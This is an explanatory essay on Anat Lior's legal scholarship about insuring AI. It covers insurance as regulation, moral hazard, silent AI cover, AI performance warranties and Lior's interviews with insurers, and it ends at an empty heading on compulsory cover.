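# Anat Lior on insurance as a form of AI regulation

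## How can an insurer regulate the people it insures?

Anat Lior is a law professor at Drexel University who writes about who should pay when artificial intelligence causes harm. In *Insuring AI* (2022), she argued that any policy response to such harm must include insurance, because insurers can steer the behavior of the firms they cover. Earlier legal scholars developed the idea of the insurer as a kind of regulator by studying car accidents, house fires, medical malpractice and leaking fuel tanks.

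### What a liability insurer does

Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for harm to someone else. If a driver injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian claims against the driver and the driver's insurer pays, up to a maximum called the policy limit. First-party insurance, such as health or fire insurance, pays for the policyholder's own losses. In both cases, the policyholder pays a small, certain premium in exchange for cover against a large, uncertain loss, and the insurer spreads the large losses across everyone in its pool.

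Before selling a policy, an insurer decides whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what conditions, a process called underwriting. It bases these decisions on loss data, the records of past claims and harms that it uses to estimate future ones. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Kyle Logue, 2015) explains that insurers collect such information when a customer applies and again when a customer claims. They also pool it through industry bodies called rating bureaus. Pooling matters because a single firm rarely has enough accidents to learn from. A firm with a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident can expect one every fifty years, while an insurer that covers a thousand such firms can expect about twenty a year and look for what they have in common.

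However, insured people tend to take less care because someone else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, deters carelessness by making careless people pay. Moral hazard is especially awkward for liability insurance because the insurer pays instead.

### An illustration

In this invented example, a firm faces a 2% yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss to $50,000. The insurer starts by charging a premium equal to the expected loss, leaving aside its expenses and profit.

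| The firm's position | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Result of buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 expected loss | $50,000 expected loss + $30,000 | Saves $20,000 |
| Flat premium | $100,000 premium | $100,000 premium + $30,000 | Costs $30,000 |
| Premium that falls with the risk | $100,000 premium | $50,000 premium + $30,000 | Saves $20,000 |

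An uninsured firm able to base its decision on average losses would buy the safeguard. Under a flat premium, the same firm has no financial reason to buy it, because the firm would spend $30,000 and the insurer would get the whole $50,000 reduction in expected losses. This is moral hazard in its simplest form. If the premium falls with the risk, the firm has a reason to buy the safeguard without anyone ordering it to, because it comes out $20,000 a year ahead, as it would without insurance.

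To justify the discount, though, the insurer needs loss data showing that the safeguard halves the chance of an accident. It also needs a way to check that the firm has installed the safeguard and keeps it running.

The traditional remedy for moral hazard is a cruder one, the deductible, which leaves the first part of any loss with the policyholder. Suppose the firm pays a flat premium and bears the first $500,000 itself. Its expected share of the loss is then $10,000 a year. The safeguard would cut that to $5,000, a saving far too small to justify spending $30,000. The deductible would have to reach $3 million before the safeguard paid for itself, and the firm would then be carrying most of the risk it bought insurance to avoid.

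### Baker's account of insurance as regulation

In *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation* (2005), the insurance law scholar Tom Baker drew on interviews with lawyers in Florida and Connecticut and concluded that insurance governs how tort law operates in practice. One lawyer said a good case requires liability, damages and a defendant who can pay, and added, "I need collectibility first." For most individuals and small organizations, insurance is the only asset a plaintiff can count on collecting. People without it are often judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, so liability does not fully deter them. Baker argued that, in practice, having insurance has become an element of liability.

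Policy limits also work as caps on damages, even for many defendants with money of their own. In Texas in 2002, only 31 of 9,723 paid liability claims involved a payment above the limit. Exclusions, which are policy terms that remove certain kinds of loss from cover, affect what plaintiffs allege. Nearly all American policies for bodily injury exclude intentional harm, so a lawyer whose client was hit with a baseball bat has good reason to describe the blow as careless.

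Baker also noted that insurers handle claims in bulk. An insurer decides whether to fight or settle each case with its thousands of other cases in mind, and its staff replace the law's case-by-case inquiry into fault with rules of thumb, such as that the driver behind pays for a rear-end collision. His sixth effect, which he thought might be the essay's only new idea, is that negotiations over the scope of cover (who must carry insurance, for how much, and against which liabilities) largely determine where tort law applies at all. He acknowledged that interviews of this kind cannot establish how widespread the practices are.

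So far this is regulation of lawsuits. The step from there to the policyholder's own conduct is short, and Baker and Rick Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, took it. Once an insurer has accepted financial responsibility for someone's liability, it has a reason to stop the claim from arising in the first place. They list seven activities through which insurers can act on that reason:

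- Pricing by risk gives policyholders a reason to avoid claims, as in the illustration. It also informs them. A discount tells a firm which precautions work, and the firm can believe it, because an insurer that gets its prices wrong loses money.
- Underwriting lets an insurer turn an applicant away, or pass on advice in the course of asking questions. Baker and Swedloff keep it apart from pricing because an insurer may believe in a precaution and still be unable to put a number on it, or find it too expensive to check.
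- Contract design keeps some of the risk with the policyholder. Deductibles do this for small losses, policy limits for very large ones, and coinsurance, under which the policyholder pays a share of the loss, for everything in between. Insurers of large companies also write "laser" exclusions aimed at one kind of claim against one customer.
- Claims management puts the insurer in charge of the defense and the settlement, or at least gives it a say. This holds down the cost of a claim once harm has happened, and it teaches the insurer what went wrong.
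- Loss prevention services are advice on avoiding accidents. An insurer stands behind its advice in a way that a consultant does not: if a covered loss occurs the insurer pays, whether the advice was good or bad, while a client has to prove negligence to recover from the consultant.
- Research and education produce safety codes, training and test results that help people beyond the insurer's own customers.
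- Dealings with public regulators include lobbying for safety rules, such as those on seatbelts and airbags, which the government then enforces.

Almost all insurers use the first four tools to some degree. Loss prevention services are less common, and only some insurers and their trade associations do research or lobby. Baker and Swedloff do not assume that insurers use these tools only to control moral hazard, or that the tools always work. The tools also depend on the insurer having money at stake. Most gun violence, for instance, falls under the exclusion for intentional harm, and liability insurers do little to prevent it.

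### The stronger thesis: insurers in place of regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that private insurers can, and sometimes do, regulate risky conduct better than the government, and that it could make sense to "outsource" some regulation to them. They argued that insurance can reduce carelessness because it turns a vague threat of liability into specific precautions with prices attached. Economists had mostly treated insurance as a cause of carelessness, to be contained through partial coverage.

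Their first reason is that insurers already have to gather much of the information a safety regulator needs, because they use it to set prices. A safety regulator has to know how people behave, how they should behave and how large the penalty for falling short should be. Agencies often inspect only a small sample of the conduct they oversee, and courts see only what the parties put before them.

The second reason is that insurers make money by using what they know. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses profit and can eventually go out of business, whereas an official who sets a standard badly does not bear the cost of the resulting accidents. Competition adds to the pressure. In the illustration, an insurer that discovered the safeguard before its rivals could require it and charge $50,000, leaving the customer with a total bill of $80,000 while the rivals charged $100,000. Insurers also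 have a reason to prevent covered losses after the customer has paid the premium, because they keep the money they would have paid out.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also think that insurers regulate in a better form than governments do. Government safety rules tend to be mandates, while insurers offer what the Cato Institute's condensed version of the article calls a menu of safety choices and corresponding prices. If a second firm in the illustration had the same risk but its safeguard cost $70,000, a mandate would make it spend that much to avoid $50,000 of expected harm. A premium that follows the risk would lead the first firm to buy the safeguard and the second to do without. The premium then works like a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others.

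That last claim holds only if the amount the insurer pays matches the harm, and Baker's findings give some reason to doubt that it does. When a policy limit or an exclusion leaves victims unpaid, the premium reflects only the part of the harm that the insurer covers.

### Cars and houses

Many of the examples come from car insurance. Insurers charge according to a driver's accident record, and they gave discounts, often of 20%, to owners who installed Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry the device, so each one protects other people's cars too. Individual buyers would not pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars has a reason to. The industry also funds the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings that are often stricter than the government's. The ratings steer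 buyers toward safer cars and put pressure on manufacturers to improve their designs.

What an insurer encourages also depends on the kind of insurance it sells. An insurer that pays only for its own customer's injuries has reason to favor large, heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside them. A liability insurer pays for injuries to people in the other car, so it has reason to charge more to cover heavy vehicles.

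Baker and Swedloff, who studied the same industry, were more cautious. They expected prices to affect which cars people buy and whether teenagers drive, but found little statistical research on the effects of risk-based pricing. They found no car insurer that tailored safety advice to individual drivers. In their view, the industry's most significant efforts go into research, education and lobbying.

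Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how insurers respond to a gap in the public regulation of houses. Most buyers cannot judge how well a house would withstand a fire or a hurricane. In the United States, states and localities set building standards, and builders press to keep them loose. Insurers offer discounts for smoke detectors and sprinklers and, in Florida and other windy places, for storm shutters and metal clips that hold down the roof. The industry also grades communities on their building codes and how well they enforce them. Individual insurers may use these grades to set premiums, so a weak code can raise residents' premiums, which puts pressure on local officials to tighten it. The industry also funds a research facility that tests building techniques against simulated hurricanes, fire and hail, and the results inform both the grades and the discounts.

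These examples show insurers with the motive and the means to reduce harm, but they contain less evidence of how much harm the insurers prevented. The article's evidence for that comes from underground fuel tanks. When a change in the law forced tank owners to move from government cleanup funds to private insurance, with premiums that reflected each owner's risk and record, accidents fell by more than 20%. In Michigan alone, the change prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved an estimated $400 million in cleanup costs. The comparison is between two ways of covering the same loss, much like the second and third rows of the table above, and not between insurers and safety inspectors.

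### What remains for the law

According to the abstract of *Outsourcing Regulation*, the role of law shrinks to administering "simple rules of absolute liability or no liability" in the areas that insurers already regulate more than the government does. The law decides who bears a loss, and those who bear it go to insurers for both cover and safety instructions. Judges would have less need to work out what a careful manufacturer should have done.

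The choice between the two rules still matters because it determines which insurer does the regulating. If manufacturers are never liable for injuries from their products, the cost falls on the victims' health, disability and life insurers, who mostly don't know which products their customers own. Under strict liability, manufacturers are legally responsible for harm whether or not they were careless, so the cost falls on their liability insurers, who can examine the design, the quality controls and the warnings. Ben-Shahar and Logue take this as an argument for strict liability. The law can also make insurers gatekeepers to an activity by requiring people to buy insurance, as most states do for drivers.

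They do not claim that insurers are always the better regulators, and they accept that some insurance still makes people careless. Logue himself later wrote that insurers do "surprisingly little" direct regulation, by which he meant inspecting a customer's operations and telling the customer what to change. One possible reason is tort law itself: in most states, an insurer that inspects carelessly can be liable to the people who are then hurt. Catherine Sharkey, who welcomed the article in a 2012 review for Jotwell, noted that it made claims that still awaited empirical testing. The question of when insurance reduces harm remains "much debated," according to Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

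Baker's work and *Outsourcing Regulation* therefore need different kinds of evidence. Baker describes how insurance governs. He and Swedloff offered their seven tools as a framework for research, starting with lawyers' malpractice insurance, and expected the answers to vary by line of insurance. His account holds if insurers' terms change what policyholders and litigants do, for better or worse. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue propose insurance as a substitute for safety regulation. Their proposal also requires those changes to reduce harm more than a public agency would have.

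## Why did Lior argue that insurers should help regulate AI?

In *Insuring AI*, Lior (2022) argues that insurers should cover artificial intelligence, mostly through policies they already sell, and that this would make the firms that build and use it more careful. She concedes that insurers have few past AI claims to learn from, compared with their long records for cars and fires. *Innovating Liability* (Lior, 2023) extends the argument to new technologies in general and answers several objections to it.

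### From accidents to safer firms

Lior begins with the harm AI can cause, such as a robotic security guard running over a toddler or a chatbot making slanderous comments online. Legal scholars had already proposed rules for deciding who should be liable in such cases, but she thought they had overlooked the role of insurance.

Lior expects the vast majority of businesses that affect many members of the public to buy liability insurance in the long run, even where no law requires it, because they are very likely to face lawsuits. The fear that courts might impose strict liability is enough, even if they have not yet done so. In 2023, though, she made an exception for companies as large as Google, IBM and Meta, which can pay for an accident out of their own funds and have little reason to insure unless a regulator requires it. BP paid for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill this way. Because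 companies of that size also develop much of the technology, her prediction fits smaller firms that use AI better than it fits the largest developers.

An insurer that pays for AI accidents has a reason to prevent them and the tools to try, like the insurers that Baker and Swedloff described. Lior thinks it can use those tools faster than a court can change the law. Insurers usually renew policies every year, so they can revise their prices and conditions as they learn from accidents what goes wrong. A court has to wait for someone to sue. Early cases can be odd, as when some of the first lawsuits over cars concerned frightened horses, and the rules courts make for them may outlast the machines involved.

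Finally, Lior expects insurers to make safety standards a condition of the policy, and firms to adopt the required improvements so that they stay covered. She thinks firms will also consider how much they use AI. Suppose a company's delivery robots injure one person in every 10,000 trips. The company can reduce injuries with better robots or fewer trips. A court deciding whether the company was careless will usually look at the robots, but an insurer that charges by the trip gives the company a reason to consider both options.

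Besides safety, Lior wants society to keep the benefits of AI, which she thinks outweigh its flaws. News coverage focuses on the worst accidents, and she worries that public alarm could deprive society of the technology. Insurance would let the industry grow while compensating victims. But growth can conflict with safety. If insurance halved the accidents per robot but encouraged firms to deploy three times as many robots, total accidents would rise by half. In 2023 Lior accepted this kind of trade-off in principle, writing that a world with cars, nuclear power and vaccines is far from safe but that a world without them is not one to wish for.

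### Old policies for new machines

In *Insuring AI*, Lior argues that AI doesn't need a special insurance policy because it mostly takes over activities that insurers already cover, which she calls the substitution effect. For example, software that reads X-rays does part of a radiologist's job, and malpractice insurers have records of what radiologists' mistakes cost. They can base their first estimates on those records and correct the estimates as claims come in. She adds that regulators and insurers lack the knowledge, resources and time to design a new kind of policy before AI becomes a routine part of business.

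Britain had already taken this route for cars with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which extended compulsory motor insurance to self-driving vehicles. If a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, or the owner does if the vehicle is uninsured. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament had recommended a new scheme of compulsory insurance for particular categories of robot, along with a compensation fund. Lior preferred the British approach. The European ideas were also far from becoming law. Faure and Li (2022) noted that none of the many proposals on AI liability had official status yet.

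Lior also reviewed several schemes from other scholars and from industry:

- Curtis Karnow's "Turing Registry" (1996) would have programmers submit an AI system for certification and pay a premium before selling it. Karnow argued that insurers underwrite comparably unpredictable risks every day.
- Carmakers could sell insurance with the car, as Tesla already does in some American states.
- Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility." Once a quarter of registered vehicles drive themselves, their makers would finance a fund that pays for bodily injuries regardless of fault, and victims would give up the right to sue.
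- Carrie Schroll proposed abolishing liability for self-driving accidents and paying victims from a national fund. Riders, car-sharing companies and manufacturers would pay taxes into it according to how much they benefit from the vehicles.

A national fund would pay victims reliably, but it would do less to change how companies behave. A tax based on how much a company benefits from self-driving cars does not fall when the company makes them safer, whereas an insurer can lower the company's premium.

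### Strict liability and compulsory cover

Lior writes that *Insuring AI* takes no position on which liability rule should apply to AI, but also that imposing strict liability is the best way to give insurers power over AI businesses. The statements are compatible if the second means only that a lawmaker who wants insurers to regulate should choose strict liability. Without strict liability, a firm may go uninsured in the hope of winning in court. Strict liability gives the firm more reason to buy insurance, and the insurer can then influence its conduct.

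Her neutrality is still hard to maintain, because the rest of her argument depends on firms buying insurance. She had also taken a side in a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, where she argued for strict liability by comparing AI systems to employees, whose employers are liable for the harm they cause at work.

Geistfeld (2026) raises a later objection about cost in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many accident victims already have health insurance, so when a company's liability insurer covers the same injuries, customers pay for the overlap through higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication. Even if it made AI safer, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth. Lior supports strict liability because of the leverage it gives insurers. Defending that position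 requires estimating the leverage and comparing it with these costs.

Lior wants to extend existing compulsory insurance schemes to AI, including no-fault schemes, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. But she does not support a comprehensive mandate for businesses that make or use AI, and in 2023 she repeated that she was not calling for one. These positions are consistent if the duty to insure depends on the activity, not on whether it involves AI. Someone who must insure an ordinary car would also have to insure a self-driving one, but using AI would not by itself require a firm to buy insurance.

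This leaves gaps, because compulsory car insurance doesn't help someone slandered by a chatbot. That victim depends on the company having chosen to buy insurance, and a company with too few assets to pay damages has the least reason to buy it.

### The cycle, and when it stops

*Innovating Liability* places these choices in a longer history. Lior describes a "virtuous cycle" in which a new machine injures people, courts hold its makers or users liable, and those businesses buy insurance. Because injured people can then expect someone to be able to pay, more of them sue. Courts become more willing to extend liability, and more businesses insure. Streetcar accidents accounted for a quarter of personal injury suits in New York City in 1890, and the liability insurance market grew with such litigation. Sometimes firms buy insurance first, to cover themselves against rules they expect courts to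 make. Lior expected small and medium-sized technology companies to do this.

The cycle can also stop if insurers abandon a technology. Lior gives three conditions for predicting whether they will cover a new technology or abandon it: whether they can make a profit, how regulators are likely to intervene, and whether one event could trigger many policies at once (correlated risk). Her main example of abandonment is pollution insurance. Insurers stopped offering it after a federal cleanup law in the 1980s, CERCLA, made companies strictly liable for contamination, even from before the law existed, and made any one of several polluters potentially liable for the whole cleanup cost.

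That example limits her earlier claim about strict liability, which gives insurers leverage only if they stay in the market. But CERCLA was unusually harsh because it imposed very large, uncapped costs on companies whose insurers had already set their prices. A strict liability rule that applied only to future AI accidents would let insurers charge for the risk in advance.

### Objections and replies

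Lior gives several replies to moral hazard, the oldest objection to liability insurance. One is that money cannot make up for every injury, so people have reason to be careful even when insured. This reply is weak for liability insurance because, as she notes elsewhere in the article, the policyholder has no personal stake in the harm. She argues more convincingly that insurers exclude reckless conduct, set safety conditions and earn more when their customers have fewer accidents.

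Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat dispute that last point. They argue that insurers benefit in the long term from a riskier world, because people pay premiums only when they face risks. Lior replies that regulators and the public will push insurers toward safer technology anyway, and that insurers that want risk to stay steady will support innovation. With the second reply, she defends the claim that insurers support new technology but gives up part of the argument that they make it safer.

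Insurers also need to know whether customers meet their conditions. But according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. If nobody checks a condition, it matters mainly after an accident, when the insurer is looking for grounds to refuse the claim.

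Lior regarded the shortage of loss data as temporary. Insurers would charge high premiums at first, using their records of the same activities done without AI as a baseline, and adjust them as claims accumulated. Customers would have to share information, because an insurer can reject a claim from a customer who hid something important. Andrea Bertolini, another legal scholar, had warned that the old records may become obsolete once robots do the work. Lior answered that people will use AI only where it is safer than what it replaces, so the old records should overstate the danger. But firms may also adopt AI because it is cheaper.

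Even if AI is safer on average, its risks can be correlated. Cars running the same software can all fail together, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Lior acknowledges this danger and suggests that manufacturers could run their products on separate platforms and that insurers could pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. Overall, she expects AI accidents to resemble car and workplace accidents more than terrorist attacks, whose risk some scholars consider impossible to price.

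Lior's reply on exclusions is in tension with her preference for existing policies. Many of these policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which is known as silent AI. In 2023 Lior predicted that insurers would gradually exclude AI harms they had not meant to cover, and that customers would buy specialized additions to restore that cover, as had happened with cyber insurance. She thought this would make clear who was covered for what, but it would also produce the AI-specific insurance that *Insuring AI* had called unnecessary.

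In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they predict that separate AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), the AI policies sold so far are mostly narrow and often cover risks that older policies may already include.

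When a self-driving car crashes, the carmaker, the software supplier and the owner may each have contributed, which makes it harder to assign liability and to price insurance. In 2022 Lior argued that no-fault compensation avoids disputes over blame and makes it more predictable who will pay the victim. The British law is similar in that the victim can claim directly from the car's insurer. But someone still has to establish the cause if premiums are to encourage safety at the company that could have prevented the crash.

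Hacking is another cause of harm outside the policyholder's control. *Insuring AI* lists it among the barriers to liability, and *Innovating Liability* discusses it through cyber insurance. Hackers may demand more ransoms because they know an insurer will pay. An insurer cannot set conditions for the hacker, so Lior relies on insurers to make customers improve their defenses, with help from government. The insurer may also refuse to pay. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments attributed to Russia, insurers refused a claim from the drug company Merck, arguing that the policy excluded acts of war. Merck won in court in 2022, but a firm could face the same dispute if a state-backed hacker breached its AI system.

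The hardest case is what Lior calls the singularity, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people across many fields, or that can improve its own general abilities. In 2023 she thought this was decades away, if it ever came. She classed its dangers as "unknown unknowns," risks that nobody has yet identified, and admitted that insurers might be unable to cover them. But she predicted that they would try, because demand would be immense and they could limit their losses with exclusions and caps.

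However, insurers can't work out what to charge from demand alone, and Lior herself expected them to withdraw partly because AI could cause enormous losses all at once. As a fallback, she proposed compulsory insurance, or a mandatory registry with a compensation fund. So for the most powerful AI, she returned to ideas much like those of Karnow and the European Parliament.

### Did insurers make boilers and mills safer?

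Lior's confidence in insurers rests partly on their record during the Industrial Revolution. Steam boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America, and insurers estimated that the explosions killed more than 7,000 people between 1833 and 1907. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect its customers' boilers and advise on safety. Boiler insurers also collected accident statistics that let engineers compare designs scientifically for the first time. Lior quotes the legal historian John Fabian Witt, who concluded that these measures "sharply reduced the incidence of boiler explosions."

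The figures in Lior's article do not establish that Hartford's inspections made boilers safer. According to the company's own history, there was almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 a year. For 1880 to 1886, the company estimated about a thousand, or more than 140 a year. The yearly total was higher after more than a decade of inspections than before they began. Many more factories were using steam by then, so the chance that any one boiler would explode may well have fallen. Lior does not give the number of boilers in use, which is needed to check this.

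Even if the explosion rate fell, stronger materials, better engineering or public safety laws could also have made boilers safer. A fair test would compare inspected boilers with uninspected ones of similar age and design, and allow for the possibility that careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. The history is better evidence that insurers can gather safety knowledge about a new machine than of how many explosions they prevented.

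Fire insurance gives more direct support for extending old policies to new risks. In late eighteenth-century Britain, factories concentrated far more property and machinery in one place than the workshops insurers were used to covering. From the 1790s, fires in textile mills and warehouses often cost the London insurers more than they collected in premiums. The insurers kept selling the same basic policy but gathered information and changed their prices. Their underwriting also influenced how mills and warehouses were designed and what they were built from. Lior gives no figures for how many fires this prevented.

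Both histories also mainly concern people insuring their own property. A mill owner whose boiler exploded could lose the mill, and perhaps his life, whatever the insurer paid. According to Lior, American companies began to sell liability insurance only in the late 1880s, about twenty years after Hartford opened. A firm whose AI system harms a stranger may lose much less than the mill owner, so its insurer has to provide more of the incentive to be careful.

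### A larger part for government

Lior gives insurers a supporting role, whereas Ben-Shahar and Logue wanted insurers to take over some safety regulation. In slides for a 2023 talk on *Insuring AI*, Lior wrote that insurance is "not a stand-alone solution" and should complement tort law, legislation and other regulation. *Innovating Liability* also warns against expecting for-profit insurers to look after the public interest on their own.

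Lior argues that the government's role goes beyond deciding who is liable, and that regulators must make sure the makers and users of new technology can buy insurance. They could adapt New York's 2021 guidance on cyber insurance, which asks insurers to find and manage the silent risks in their policies and to hire people with the relevant expertise. She adds that if lawmakers cap what insurers or defendants pay, they should say who pays the rest. After a 2008 train crash in Chatsworth, California, a federal law limited the total award to $200 million, although the judge thought the victims should have received at least $264 million.

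Lior suggests that the government could pay for the largest AI losses under a scheme like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under that law, once insured losses from an attack pass $200 million, the government reimburses an insurer for 80% of its payments above a deductible, up to an overall annual limit of $100 billion. This encourages insurers to offer cover they would otherwise refuse. But it also weakens their incentive to prevent losses, on which Lior's argument depends, because an insurer above its deductible saves only 20 cents for each dollar of loss it prevents.

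## What did Lior learn from the insurance industry?

In 2022 and 2023, Lior reasoned mostly from history and legal scholarship about what insurers would do, but for *E/Insuring the AI Age* (Lior, 2025) she asked insurers themselves. She wanted to know whether AI needs its own kind of policy and how insurers should underwrite it, whether existing liability policies cover AI harms, and what role legislators should play.

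Between June 2024 and February 2025, Lior interviewed insurers, reinsurers, brokers, AI companies and businesses that use AI. Most were in the United States or Britain, and some spoke anonymously. She does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, so it is hard to know how much weight to give her reports of what "most" participants thought.

Lior also discloses two connections to the industry. The research department of WTW, a large insurance broker, supported the study, and at least three of her interviewees worked there. She consults for Testudo, a start-up developing AI insurance, and interviewed its two co-founders. The two companies have different interests in her first question, since WTW can keep selling its existing policies while Testudo needs a market for new ones.

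### Silent AI

"Silent AI" is AI risk that an insurance policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. The term comes from "silent cyber," the same problem with hacking and data breaches in policies that insurers wrote before they had considered those risks. Lior examined twelve kinds of existing policy and found that most could cover some AI harms, but the limits were often unclear.

In 2023, a Samsung employee pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. A traditional cyber policy pays when customers sue over leaked personal data, but Samsung had leaked its own secrets. Lior thinks such a policy might not cover that loss. Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers technology companies when their mistakes harm customers, usually requires negligence. Negligence may be hard to prove if nobody can explain why a model produced a harmful answer. Coverage under product liability insurance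 may depend on whether a court regards AI as a product or a service.

Many clients accepted this uncertainty. Alexandru Lascu, who manages insurance at the automation company UiPath, told Lior that his policies neither excluded nor mentioned AI. He would have welcomed clearer wording but thought it too early to buy a separate AI policy. WTW's head of cyber insurance for North America said ambiguity works in the policyholder's favor, and expected insurers to rewrite their policies once they had seen enough claims. A few had already started. The cyber insurer Coalition added a clause in March 2024 to clarify its cover for AI incidents, and a couple of others had introduced exclusions.

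Silent cover is one reason Abraham and Sharkey think worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated or unwarranted. It offers some reassurance that victims will be paid, but less that firms will be careful. An insurer that has not noticed it covers a risk has not priced it or attached any safety conditions to it. Its customers pay the same premium however they use AI, so the cover creates moral hazard without any of the usual remedies.

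### Two policies written for AI

Lior identified seven companies that sold or were developing insurance specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re was the first major one, in 2018. An AI company was having trouble convincing customers that its product worked, and asked Munich Re to back its promises.

Under the resulting policy, the seller of an AI product guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, such as blocking particular types of malware. If the product falls short, Munich Re pays what the seller owes under the guarantee. Other versions cover a company's losses from AI it built itself, such as when a bank's system overvalues a house, and lawsuits by people who say a company's AI harmed them. A performance guarantee is easier to price than a lawsuit because the insurer can test how often the product misses the agreed threshold, without waiting for courts to decide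 what counts as careless.

Munich Re also owns HSB, the Hartford boiler insurer. HSB now guarantees the performance of WINT's AI system, which detects water leaks in buildings, and offers the system to its own policyholders to reduce leaks. This resembles its old work on boilers, except that the new technology is the safety device rather than the hazard.

Armilla, a start-up in Toronto, sells a similar warranty backed by reinsurers, as well as liability insurance. Before offering the warranty, it tests the AI product on 10 to 12 dimensions, with 10 to 15 tests for each. It considers the model's training data, who built the model and how customers will use it. The premium is a percentage of the product's license fees and depends on how risky and complex the model is. If the model fails, Armilla refunds the customer up to the amount of those fees. A business that paid $200,000 for a license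 and lost $2 million because of a faulty model would get back at most $200,000.

Armilla's testing gives sellers a reason to build more reliable products, but the warranty protects the paying customer, while a stranger injured by the same product depends on liability insurance. Testudo's founders told Lior that evaluations of AI systems are poor predictors of whether a company will be sued. Testudo has a commercial interest in another method, built on its own data, but the claim is plausible because a test can show how often a model makes mistakes without showing which mistakes will lead to expensive lawsuits.

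### What insurers ask of their clients

Lior calls insurers "quasi-regulators," meaning bodies that can enforce rules in their industry without legal authority to regulate it. Some interviewees thought the word was too strong because what they do is give advice. But all the insurers accepted a duty to help their clients reduce risk. They mostly described education, such as teaching employees what not to type into a chatbot, or encouraging companies to write internal rules for using AI.

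Lior concluded that these tools are "too obscure to be deemed useful at the moment." Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, described the current approach as nudging clients toward generic good practice. He did not think insurers knew enough yet to reward specific techniques. Lior expects this to improve as insurers see more claims. But she also writes that her study adds evidence that insurers actively reduce the risks of new technology. The interviews support a weaker claim, that insurers want to do this and may be able to later. The article reports no case of a client changing an AI system because an insurer required it.

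The main obstacle is that insurers have little data on losses from AI. Large cyber insurers told Lior that they had not seen enough explicit AI claims to decide how to handle them. One broker expected lawyers to charge very high fees for the first AI cases, which would raise premiums. Claire Davey of Relm, an insurer in Bermuda, was less worried because a regulation that lists its fines gives insurers figures they can use. For the most serious violations, the EU's AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This helps an insurer estimate how much a fine could cost, but not how often a model will injure someone.

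Underwriters want to know whether a company has rules for using AI, whether it tests its models for bias and whether a person checks the results. They may not get answers in a soft market, where insurers compete hard for clients and a company that dislikes these questions can go to an insurer that doesn't ask them. Insurers can be more demanding in a hard market, when cover is scarce.

This complicates Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument that competition makes insurers good regulators. In their argument, an insurer wins customers by finding a cheap safeguard and lowering its premiums. But if nobody has the data to show that a safeguard works, the insurer can't offer much of a discount for it, and its questions are just a nuisance to the client. Lior also wants insurance to be widely available, but on her account insurers have the most influence when cover is hard to get.

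Brokers affect demand too, because they advise companies on which policies to buy. Most saw little need for AI policies and told clients that their existing cover was enough. An anonymous participant suggested that brokers also want to protect their power over insurers that have new products to sell. Lior thinks brokers will change their advice only after insurers begin excluding AI, which may be too late for clients who have already suffered a loss.

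Insurance could also weaken human oversight, one of the safeguards that underwriters ask about. Testudo's founders said that insurance could "take humans out of the loop," because a company would no longer need a person to absorb the liability for an AI system's decisions. They added that insurers should cover only companies that meet safety standards, and that insurance should complement other controls. Some cyber underwriters worried that removing people would lead to more AI-powered attacks. If human checks do prevent accidents, an insurer that lets clients drop them needs another way to limit the risk. Lior's interviews suggest that insurers do not yet know which alternatives work.

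### Why Amazon expects to buy little cover

Matt Gaschel, a senior manager of corporate risk and insurance at Amazon, told Lior that the company bought cyber insurance from outside insurers and had not faced significant AI exclusions. He saw some value in a separate AI policy but doubted that the cover would justify its price for a company of Amazon's size. He expected Amazon to buy only the minimum its contracts require. In cyber insurance, those minimums usually range from $10 million to $25 million.

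Amazon can use other methods, including the bond market and a captive insurer, which is owned by the firm or firms it insures. A captive keeps the premium within the group, but it also keeps the risk there. Gaschel said a widespread cyber event would quickly exhaust a captive's funds, so he preferred to use a captive for the first layer of losses and buy outside insurance for larger losses.

Insurers are reluctant too, because they see a company like Amazon as a concentration of risk. One failure could affect both the company and its enormous number of customers. The specialist AI insurers told Lior they were targeting small and medium-sized companies instead. She concludes that the traditional insurance industry may not be able to handle the largest technology companies.

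She is more hopeful about group captives, which are insurers that several companies own together and could use to cover their AI risks. Because the members share the losses, they would have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. But if they all depended on the same AI model or cloud provider, one failure could hit every member at once.

### What should legislators do?

Most interviewees thought early legislation would do more harm than good, apart from general guidance and some clarity about silent AI. This is not surprising, since insurers have an interest in light regulation of their own business. But one underwriter thought governments leave too much to insurers, and called insurance "the tax due to lack of regulatory or risk management action." Lior also prefers a light approach for now, but she considers five options.

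#### Compulsory cover

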